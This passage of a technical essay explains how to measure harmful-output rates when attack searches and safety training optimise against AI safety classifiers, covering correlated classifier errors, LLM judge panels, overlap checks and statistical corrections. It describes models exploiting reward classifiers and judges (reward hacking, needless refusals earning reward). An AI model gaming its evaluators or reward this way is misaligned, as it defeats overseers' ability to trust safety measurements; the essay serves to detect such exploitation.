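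P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin shows tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25% because they share the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

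The same calculation works for safety classifiers if we treat harmful and harmless replies separately. Suppose one-sixth of harmful replies are hard, 60% of all possible classifiers miss each hard one, and every classifier catches the rest. The average classifier then misses 10% of harmful replies. The variance of difficulty is 0.05, so two classifiers both miss 0.1² + 0.05 = 0.06, or 6%, of harmful replies. In the earlier example, where a filter let 20 harmful outputs through, a second classifier would miss 12 of them, even if the two developers had no contact.

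Evaluators with low error rates can still fail together, because even rare errors can be concentrated on particular items. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the whole system to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but the system needs 17 under the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable. They had to assume that spread because nobody had measured it.

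### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

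The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Using two universities didn't prevent this. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both. For one fault, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line looked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did. Someone comparing only the failure rates could easily have thought the faults were unrelated.

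Knight and Leveson thought the specification had not caused the common faults in their experiment, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities, but specifications may cause such faults in other projects. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of common faults. For safety classifiers, the written definition of harm serves as the specification. For example, if it doesn't specify whether useless instructions count as harmful, several classifiers may resolve the question in the same wrong way.

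The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Proponents of the technique attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original conclusion rejected the assumption of independence only for this application and left open whether enough programs could still make a system reliable. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption and informal arguments are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

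### When deliberate diversity does better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. If two methods of development produce programs with different weaknesses, each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones would, which is impossible on average for two draws from one population. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* recounts Littlewood and Miller's 1989 argument that varying the development method may improve reliability. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, a 2014 survey, cites later work in which diversity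 helped even when programs shared some failures, although the benefit decreased over time.

A developer choosing a classifier for the release test should therefore consider whether its errors overlap with the filter's, as well as its benchmark score. In the filter example, the second classifier catches 90% of all harmful outputs but finds only 8 of the 20 that got past the filter. A classifier that catches only 80% of all harmful outputs, but whose errors are unrelated to the filter's, would find 16, making it twice as useful here despite its lower benchmark score.

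### How similar are the mistakes of language models?

Most safety classifiers are now language models, so it matters how far language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, Helm, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

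Models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for coming from the same company. On the larger leaderboard the order was reversed, with 6.6 points for the same company and 1.4 for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both erred. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

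The team then used some of the models to grade the others without an answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they couldn't credit correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

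This measure of agreement doesn't carry over directly to safety classifiers. With only two labels there is only one wrong answer, so two classifiers that both err on an item always agree. What we need to know is how often they err on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an existing index for this, called error consistency:

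k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share that independent errors would produce given the models' accuracies. A k of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items. HarmBench's two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 93.3% of the replies. Independent errors would produce 85.8%, so k is 0.53 (or 0.43 if the validation classifier made 68 errors).

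Goel and colleagues extend this to an index called CAPA, which uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final answers. This is useful when a classifier's score guides a search. At a threshold of 0.5, harm probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite labels although they are almost the same, while 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label but would guide a search quite differently. Both indices adjust for overall accuracy but not for accuracy on each label. In the example at the start of this section, where the errors were independent within each label, k would still be 0.08. A developer should therefore calculate k separately for harmful and harmless outputs.

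One study used CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to compare nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

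Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for developers because the best available models, which are the obvious choice of judge for improving a release test, may also be the most alike. The evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, tested almost entirely on knowledge and reasoning questions. Assessing harmfulness also involves policy and judgement, so the overlap in mistakes could be quite different there.

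### Panels of judges

If one judge can't be trusted, a developer might ask several and go by their agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this on the human-labelled replies to attacks described earlier. The team scored the agreement among four judges as

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful. The score is 1 if the judges are unanimous, 0 if they split two against two, and about 0.19 if they split three against one. For several of the 100 harmful requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges were usually wrong. Averaging the judges' numerical scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

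The team also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three judges all got wrong. In three reported cases, accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. The team takes this to mean that some replies are hard for judges of every design.

That is plausible, but the same drop could occur if the judges all tend to overuse one label. Suppose that four judges each flag 90% of the harmful replies and 80% of the harmless ones, and that their errors are independent given the true label. On a balanced set, each is right 55% of the time. The replies that three of them get wrong are nearly all harmless, and on those the fourth is right only about 20% of the time. The reported accuracies combine both labels, so they can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The practical result for a panel is the same either way, because each judge would usually flag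 a harmless reply. The remedies differ, though, because judges that share a tendency but not their specific errors can still add information to one another.

How much a panel helps depends on how it combines verdicts. The table shows the share of harmful replies a panel misses when its classifiers' errors are unrelated and when they are concentrated on the hard sixth. As in the earlier example, a single classifier misses 10% of harmful replies.

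| Classifiers | Majority vote, unrelated errors | Majority vote, hard sixth | One flag is enough, unrelated errors | One flag is enough, hard sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11.4% | 0.001% | 1.3% |

When classifiers find the same replies hard, a majority vote gets worse as the panel grows, because most classifiers are wrong on each hard reply and a larger panel is more likely to vote with that majority. Eckhardt and Lee found the same for software when more than half of all possible programs fail on some inputs. Counting a reply as harmful if any classifier flags it still helps, but false positives add up. If each of five classifiers wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless replies, the panel wrongly flags 5% of them.

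A recent test outside safety shows that a majority vote can lose much of its accuracy when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models that were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently would have reached over 99% by majority vote. In this test, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

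Panels can also supply the reward during training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues optimised language models against several reward models at once. They used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty when the scores disagreed, which greatly reduced overoptimisation in their experiments. Later that year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, the language model could exploit errors that all the members shared, because such errors produce no disagreement for these rules to detect.

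Once an attacker has trained on the combined score of a panel of classifiers, none of them is still held out. A developer with only three good classifiers must therefore choose between using all three in the search, which makes the reward more robust, and reserving at least one for a more informative release test.

### Rules, people and checks of real effects

Evaluators that work in quite different ways are the best candidates for a low or negative covariance. Simple text rules are the cheapest. A common one counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Mazeika and colleagues tested this rule and several classifiers on three kinds of unusual reply:

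| Kind of reply | Refusal-phrase rule: accuracy | Llama Guard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a refusal, then complies | 45% | 51% |
| Harmless text on an unrelated subject | 28% | 99% |
| Harmful text that answers a different request | 35% | 73% |

The rule often labels harmless text as harmful because such text rarely contains an apology. Llama Guard almost never makes this mistake. But both do badly on replies that begin with a refusal, perhaps because both respond to the opening words. Different kinds of evaluators can therefore still depend on the same misleading feature.

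*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 evaluators on how well they score harmful replies above harmless ones. Two old rule-based measures of word overlap, ROUGE and METEOR, beat the language-model judges. These measures compare a reply with a reference answer known to be harmful. The judges tended to overrate replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful, even when instructed to count such replies as harmless. The overlap measures probably avoid this error because an empty promise shares few words with a full answer.

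However, word overlap requires a reference answer for every request, and it can miss a harmful reply that uses different words. It would also be easy to exploit as a search objective, since a target model could raise the score by using the right vocabulary without giving a usable answer. It is more useful as an additional check on outputs from a search that never used it. Yang and colleagues also used the overlap measures to prepare 300 training examples for a new judge. Training on these examples made the judge more accurate on their benchmark, but it also means that the judge's agreement with the measures is not good evidence that both are right.

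Unlike most classifiers, people can look things up and reason about consequences, and a search can't test 10,000 attempts on a human reader. But their errors aren't automatically independent of a classifier's. Many classifiers learn from human labels, including the labellers' mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues also put their criteria for human labelling into the classifiers' instructions to improve agreement. This is sensible if the criteria are right, but any gap in them will affect both the human labels and the classifiers'. The criteria count a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, so a person and a classifier will both label malicious code harmful even if it doesn't run.

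A check of real effects determines what actually happened, as in GPT-Red's test for a leaked secret number. HarmBench checks for copyrighted text by comparing overlapping pieces of a reply with stored fingerprints of the original, allowing for small differences. Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because a language model has trouble telling an attempt to reproduce a text from a new work in a similar style. The fingerprint check doesn't respond to tone, confidence or an opening refusal, so it is unlikely to share a language model's errors about those things. It makes other errors, such as missing a close paraphrase.

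These checks often measure something narrower than a classifier does. HarmBench recorded relatively low attack success rates for copyrighted text and attributes them to a stricter standard, under which an attack succeeds only if the reply contains the text. If a classifier flags a failed attempt and the check does not, each may be correct by its own definition, so a developer must choose one definition of harm before counting the disagreement as an error. Many harms also have no such check. For example, software cannot test whether a piece of propaganda would persuade anyone.

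## How to detect overlap and correct the measured failure rate

For harms that software can't check, a developer needs to know whether the release classifier repeats the mistakes of the classifiers used earlier. The five checks below help answer this. It makes sense to do them in order, because the first takes only paperwork and the last takes many hours of reading. The human labels from the last check also let the developer correct the measured failure rate.

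### Record where each classifier came from

The record needs one row for every classifier used on the target model, and a column for what that classifier shares with the release classifier. This example uses real classifiers and an invented developer. Details of the classifiers' base models and training data come from a list in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models.

| Place in development | Classifier | Base model | Training data | Known to share with the release classifier |
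|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search objective | ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data | HH-RLHF |
| Training-data filter | WildGuard | Mistral 7B | WildGuardTrain | Nothing |
| Safety-training reward | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | In-house data | Nothing |
| Deployed filter | NemotronGuard | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron safety dataset | Base model |
| Release test | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | HH-RLHF and in-house data | – |

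The fourth row should worry the developer most, because the release test has to find what the deployed filter misses, and two classifiers that started from the same model may miss the same things. A developer who draws up the table early can still choose a different release classifier, before most of the alternatives have been used in the optimisation.

Two classifiers that both used HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, may share only its prompts. *Granite Guardian* (2024), for example, describes a classifier whose developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, paired them with replies from three models and had people label 7,000 of the pairs. The record should therefore list the source of the texts and the source of the labels separately.

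The check for overlap should also include the target model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen models generated some of the classifier's unsafe training examples and supplied preliminary labels. The combined labels agreed well with human labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9. A developer who hardens a Qwen model with Qwen3Guard should still note that the two are related.

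A record like this would also show when the same judge is used for both training and evaluation. Yao and colleagues tested whether it helps to reward a model for describing a picture accurately. When a keyword check supplied that part of the reward, the share of replies that exploited the reward rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. On a different task, answering questions about charts, a large language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, did the checking, and the share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The team concluded that such rewards help if the check is reliable. But Qwen3-VL-235B was also their evaluator, so some of the fall may come from training the model to produce replies that this judge rates well.

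"Nothing" in the last column means only that nobody has published a connection. Most of the classifiers in the *TRACE* list were trained at least partly on in-house data that outsiders can't compare, so documentation can reveal overlap but can't rule it out.

### Follow the scores as the search grows

The next check is meant to detect exploitation as it happens. At several search budgets, the developer scores the search's results with both the search classifier and a held-out classifier, and has people label a random sample. The figures below, which are invented, show the share of goals for which each classifier and the human labelers rated the search's best reply harmful.

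| Tries per goal | Search classifier | Held-out classifier | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 33% | 24% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 34% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 41% | 27% |

Much of the rise in the measured failure rate up to 100 tries is real. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tries, the share of goals counted as broken rises by 24 percentage points by the search classifier's count, seven by the held-out classifier's, and one by human reviewers'. The held-out classifier therefore seems to be making some of the same mistakes as the search classifier.

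A widening gap doesn't always indicate exploitation. Suppose neither classifier gives false positives, but the search classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and the held-out one catches 60%. If the true rate of harmful replies rises from 10% to 50%, the gap between their measured rates grows from 3 percentage points to 15, even though neither classifier has become worse at catching harmful replies.

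The human labels show how often the search classifier flags harmless replies. In the table, it must have flagged at least 4 of every 90 at the smallest budget and at least 58 of every 73 at the largest, an increase that a constant error rate can't explain.

Reading 200 replies at each budget gives a standard error of about three percentage points, which is low enough to detect this pattern but not a small one. The sample has to come from all the results at that budget, rather than only from flagged replies as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

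In a real example, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model on chart questions only for the format of its answers. The reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to 1.1 times. They also compared three training methods under a reward that strongly favoured one exact refusal phrase. On their smallest model, the method whose reward rose most slowly produced the fewest replies that exploited the reward, so a fast-rising score does not show that training is going well.

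During hardening, the developer plots the same three lines against training steps and expects all of them to fall. If the training classifier's count falls much faster than the human count, that is a warning sign.

### Exchange the classifiers

Held-out scores can differ simply because one classifier is stricter than the other. To remove that difference, the developer hardens one copy of the target model with classifier A and another with classifier B, then tests both copies with both classifiers. Suppose the failure rates are:

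| | Failures counted by A | Failures counted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened with A | 2% | 9% |
| Hardened with B | 8% | 3% |

Each copy looks safer to the classifier that trained it. The size of this advantage is

½ × [(8 − 2) + (9 − 3)] = 6 percentage points

If A is stricter than B by a fixed amount, that amount cancels out, and so does any fixed difference in real safety between the two copies. Shared errors also cancel out, so if A and B miss the same harmful replies, the result is zero, just as it would be if training had exploited nothing. A result near zero is therefore reassuring only if other evidence suggests that the two classifiers make different mistakes.

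Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this exchange in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model acts as attacker, rewriting a request, and then as defender, replying to it. WildGuard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels determine most of the reward for each role.

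The paper proves that, at an equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, the defender's reply to every attack is safe according to the reward model. The proof would therefore hold even if that model had serious blind spots. The team recognised the danger of overfitting to the training judge and offered three pieces of evidence that it had not occurred.

They first repeated the training of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. By the paper's account, WildGuard scored the results in both cases. The table gives attack success rates for four of the eleven measures:

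| Test prompts | Before training | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 30.3% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| HarmBench, plain | 16.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The version trained with Qwen3Guard did better on eight of the eleven measures, tied on one and did slightly worse on the two that test whether a model still answers harmless requests. The team argue that if the original gains had come mainly from exploiting WildGuard, changing the training classifier should have made WildGuard's scores worse.

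This is good evidence against heavy exploitation of WildGuard, but it covers only two of the four combinations of training classifier and scoring classifier. Elsewhere the paper uses the same result to show that Self-RedTeam benefits from a stronger reward model. If Qwen3Guard is the better trainer, the real improvement it produces may outweigh any advantage the other model gained by exploiting WildGuard. Scoring both models with Qwen3Guard as well would help to separate real improvement from exploitation.

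Their second piece of evidence comes from fresh attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, scored by HarmBench's test classifier instead of WildGuard. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained with WildGuard, the attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% with PAIR and from 55.5% to 33.6% with AutoDAN. Both are reductions of about 40%, close to the 41% reduction on WildGuardTest. The prompts differ, so the match may be partly luck, but a model that had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard should have shown a smaller reduction here.

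GPT-4o judged the attacks from a third method, X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns. GPT-4o also planned those attacks, so it was independent of the training but not of the search. The attack success rate fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four out of 50 requests.

As the third piece of evidence, Liu and colleagues cite four benchmarks, including XSTest and StrongREJECT, which they say are scored against predefined labels instead of by a guard model. Those labels show whether a prompt is harmful, but something still has to decide whether the model's reply was a refusal. Ai2, which developed WildGuard, gives XSTest as an example of a benchmark that needs such a judgement, and offers WildGuard for the purpose. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues likewise describe sending answers to "the harmfulness or refusal classifier". If that classifier was WildGuard, scores on these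 benchmarks repeat the training judge's errors.

The same appendix reveals an error that switching classifiers would not find. The software cuts each answer to 512 tokens (word pieces) before classification, although the model may write up to 8,192, including its reasoning. A classifier that receives the shortened text cannot detect any harmful passage that comes after the cut.

The HarmBench scores are the most convincing because the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard have different developers and base models. Self-RedTeam probably made its models safer against single-message attacks. None of the three tests had people read the replies, so we don't know how many failures every classifier missed.

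### Look where training improved the score

A classifier's mistakes matter most where they earn a reward, and an average over all outputs can hide them. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate what they call the newly rewarded failure rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the model before and after training.
2. Score both replies with the training reward.
3. Keep the prompts on which the new reply scores higher.
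4. Have a separate judge count the failures among those new replies.

In symbols, the rate is

P(new reply fails | reward of new reply > reward of old reply)

The developer compares the conditional failure rate, measured on prompts where the reward improved, with the failure rate over all prompts. Suppose the new reply gets a higher reward on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge labels 300 of those 600 replies and 100 of the other 400 as failures. The overall failure rate is 40%, but the conditional rate is 50%, so failures are more common where the reward improved. After hardening, the developer makes the same comparison for prompts where the classifier's harm score fell, counting as failures the replies that people still find harmful.

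A higher conditional rate doesn't quite show that training actively creates failures, though Yao and colleagues take it as confirmation. The old reply may have been just as bad. In their simplest reward, each word lowers the score by 0.01 points. If a model needlessly refuses a question before training and refuses it in fewer words afterwards, the new refusal earns a higher reward and counts as a newly rewarded failure. Requiring the judge to have passed the old reply would remove such cases.

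The rate can also miss damage that training caused. Under the same reward, answering a harmless question earned three points more than refusing it, before adjustments for length and repetition. A model that switched from answering to refusing would usually lose reward on that question, so the question would drop out of the calculation. The conditional rate only detects failures that earn more reward on the same prompt, so it misses habits that spread from other prompts.

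Comparing replies in pairs can reveal declines that an average misses. When the reward also considered the answer's content, the average quality of the team's largest model rose by 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but 26.4% of its replies became worse. Instead of human labels, the team used a judge from the same model family as the models it judged, so a developer adopting the method should have people check at least part of the conditional group.

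### Read both flagged and unflagged outputs

The first four checks can reveal a problem, but they don't give the true failure rate. For that, people have to read a random sample of the outputs the release classifier flagged and another of those it passed, without seeing its verdicts.

Suppose that a classifier flags 12% of a model's outputs. Readers find that 120 of 200 flagged outputs are harmful (60%), and so are 3 of 300 unflagged ones (1%). The estimated failure rate is

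0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 1% = 8.1%

with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, even though it contained only three harmful outputs, because each of those stands for so many others.

Finding none would not show that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

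p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If all 300 outputs in a sample of unflagged outputs are labeled harmless, the upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged outputs is 1%. If 880,000 outputs went unflagged, up to about 8,800 of them could still be harmful. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require labeling about 3,000 outputs and finding all of them harmless.

Labelling a random sample becomes expensive when failures are rare. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject continuations of a story in which anyone gets hurt. It set the threshold so strictly that the classifier rejected more than half of the proposed continuations. Redwood estimated that 0.003% of the remaining outputs contained an injury, compared with 2.5% in the original data. At a rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000.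 Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.003% would take about 100,000 labels with no failures, or about $33,000 at the same price.

Redwood's contractors found failures far more cheaply by deliberately searching for them. With software that suggested wording changes, they found one every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Most of that saving seems to come from the deliberate search rather than the software, since the tools only doubled the contractors' speed in follow-up experiments. The contractors could also write continuations that the language model would hardly ever have produced.

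Redwood then trained the classifier on several thousand of these examples. Finding a failure now took 26 minutes instead of 13, while the estimated failure rate on ordinary outputs went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a change well within the uncertainty. Deliberate search measures how hard failures are to find, which a developer worried about attackers needs to know. The developer can't calculate from this how often failures occur, which random sampling measures.

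### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Reading a new random sample for every measurement takes a lot of work, so developers may want to measure the classifier's error rates once and use them to correct its count of failures. Rogan and Gladen published this method in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models.

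It uses two quantities. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier leaves unflagged. The flagged outputs consist of the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

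With 12% flagged, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. The result depends heavily on the two error rates, as these invented cases show:

| Outputs | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 12% | 90% | 95% | 8.2% |
| Replies to optimised attacks | 12% | 90% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary replies | 3% | 90% | 98% | 1.1% |
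| Replies after hardening | 3% | 40% | 98% | 2.6% |

In the second row, search has lowered the specificity, and a developer who kept the old figure of 95% would overstate the true failure rate more than threefold. In the last row, hardening has lowered the sensitivity, and a developer who kept the old figure would understate the true failure rate by more than half. A developer must therefore calibrate the classifier (estimate its sensitivity and specificity) on the kind of outputs it will score.

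An impossible corrected rate can be a useful warning. If a hardened model produces no flagged outputs and the developer assumes a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is −5.9%, which suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong. If the developer recalibrates and finds that the classifier now misses every harmful output and flags no harmless ones, the correction becomes zero divided by zero. No formula can recover the failure rate from a classifier that gives every output the same label.

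The error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n tested outputs, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set.

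The first row of the table uses 10,000 tested outputs and a calibration set of 300 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The full method gives a 95% interval from 5.0% to 10.9%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because most outputs are harmless and a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a great deal. Testing more outputs would hardly narrow the interval, but increasing the harmless calibration examples from 300 to 1,000 narrows it to between 6.5% and 10.0%.

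Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, such as ten examples of each kind, and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

### When an old calibration misleads

Lee and colleagues also show that the correction stays valid when the calibration set and the test outputs come from different distributions. For example, a developer could calibrate on a set that is half harmful and then apply the correction to a model with a failure rate of 1%. Multiplying by precision lacks this advantage because precision changes whenever the share of harmful outputs changes.

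But the proof assumes that the classifier's errors depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Its main diagnostic is the denominator of the correction, Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any calibration error.

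Fiedler tested two judges on answers to multiple-choice biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The Gemma judge might share errors with a model from its own family, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the Mistral Large judge shows a similar one. In one of the biology comparisons, a correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked the more accurate model lower, with an interval that excluded zero.

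Nobody had optimised either model against these judges. Comparing a target model before and after hardening is harder, because the classifier's sensitivity is likely to differ between the two versions. If the developer uses one calibration for both versions, the corrected improvement may be further from the truth than the raw one. In Fiedler's simulations, when the calibration gap between two models was large, correcting with a shared calibration gave a more biased comparison than no correction.

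### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids assuming that error rates carry over. Prediction-powered inference combines a small random sample that people have labelled with the classifier's verdicts on all outputs. Fiedler gives the formula for a recent version, PPI++, which for a failure rate is

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

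Suppose people read 500 randomly chosen outputs and find 7% harmful. The classifier flags 10% of those 500, but 12% of all 10,000 outputs, so the sample seems to contain slightly fewer harmful outputs than the whole set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 7 + (12 − 10) = 9%. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the classifier and reports 7%. The method sets λ to make the estimate's variance small, so an accurate classifier gets more weight than a poor one.

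Classifier errors of any kind, including those that a search has exploited, do not bias the estimate much, because the average error appears in both flagged rates and cancels. If the classifier flags nothing after hardening, both rates are zero and the estimate equals the human rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can fail in this case.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the ones being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the labelled outputs come from elsewhere, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can stay accurate if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. That makes Rogan–Gladen useful for routine monitoring between training runs. For a release test after optimisation against a classifier, prediction-powered inference is safer because the classifier's error rates may have changed.

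Correcting the measured failure rate still requires human labels. If the classifier misses nearly all the remaining failures, it adds almost no information, and the developer needs about as many labels as for a purely human audit.

### Reporting the result and setting a release rule

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected estimate rather than a judge's raw count alone, with an interval that covers uncertainty from both the test and the calibration labels. Fiedler adds that researchers should report J for each model, with its own interval, and the difference in J between any models they compare. If that difference is clearly not zero, the models need separate calibrations. An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that they can share one, because a small calibration set produces wide intervals.

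A developer should treat any corrected estimate with caution when J is low. Earlier work in epidemiology, which Fiedler cites, found that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The developer should therefore also report the raw flagged rate, the number of human labels, and which outputs were labeled.

The upper end of the interval is more useful than the estimate for deciding whether to release. Suppose the developer will accept a failure rate of at most 10%. In the earlier example with 400 calibration labels, the estimate of about 8% is within the limit, but the interval extends to 10.9%, so the developer can't yet claim to have met the limit. With the larger calibration set, the upper end is 10.0%, which is borderline.

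Under such a rule, a small or poor test delays release, whereas a rule based on the estimate alone lets a model through on little evidence. The drawback is that safe models often fail small tests. Suppose that the limit is 1%, that people read a random sample of outputs, and that the developer releases the model only if the 95% upper bound is below the limit. The last column gives the chance of passing for a model whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the rule allows:

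| Outputs read | Most harmful outputs allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

In each row, a model with a true failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. Reading more outputs gives a model that meets the standard a fair chance of passing, without relaxing the standard.

The bound covers only random sampling error. It doesn't allow for readers who misjudge outputs, or for test prompts that differ from what users and attackers will send. The bound can also be narrow and wrong if the developer calculates it from the classifier's verdicts using a calibration done before hardening. The developer should therefore draw the labelled sample from the final model's outputs, after the last round of training against any classifier.

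## What an optimiser learns from repeated release tests

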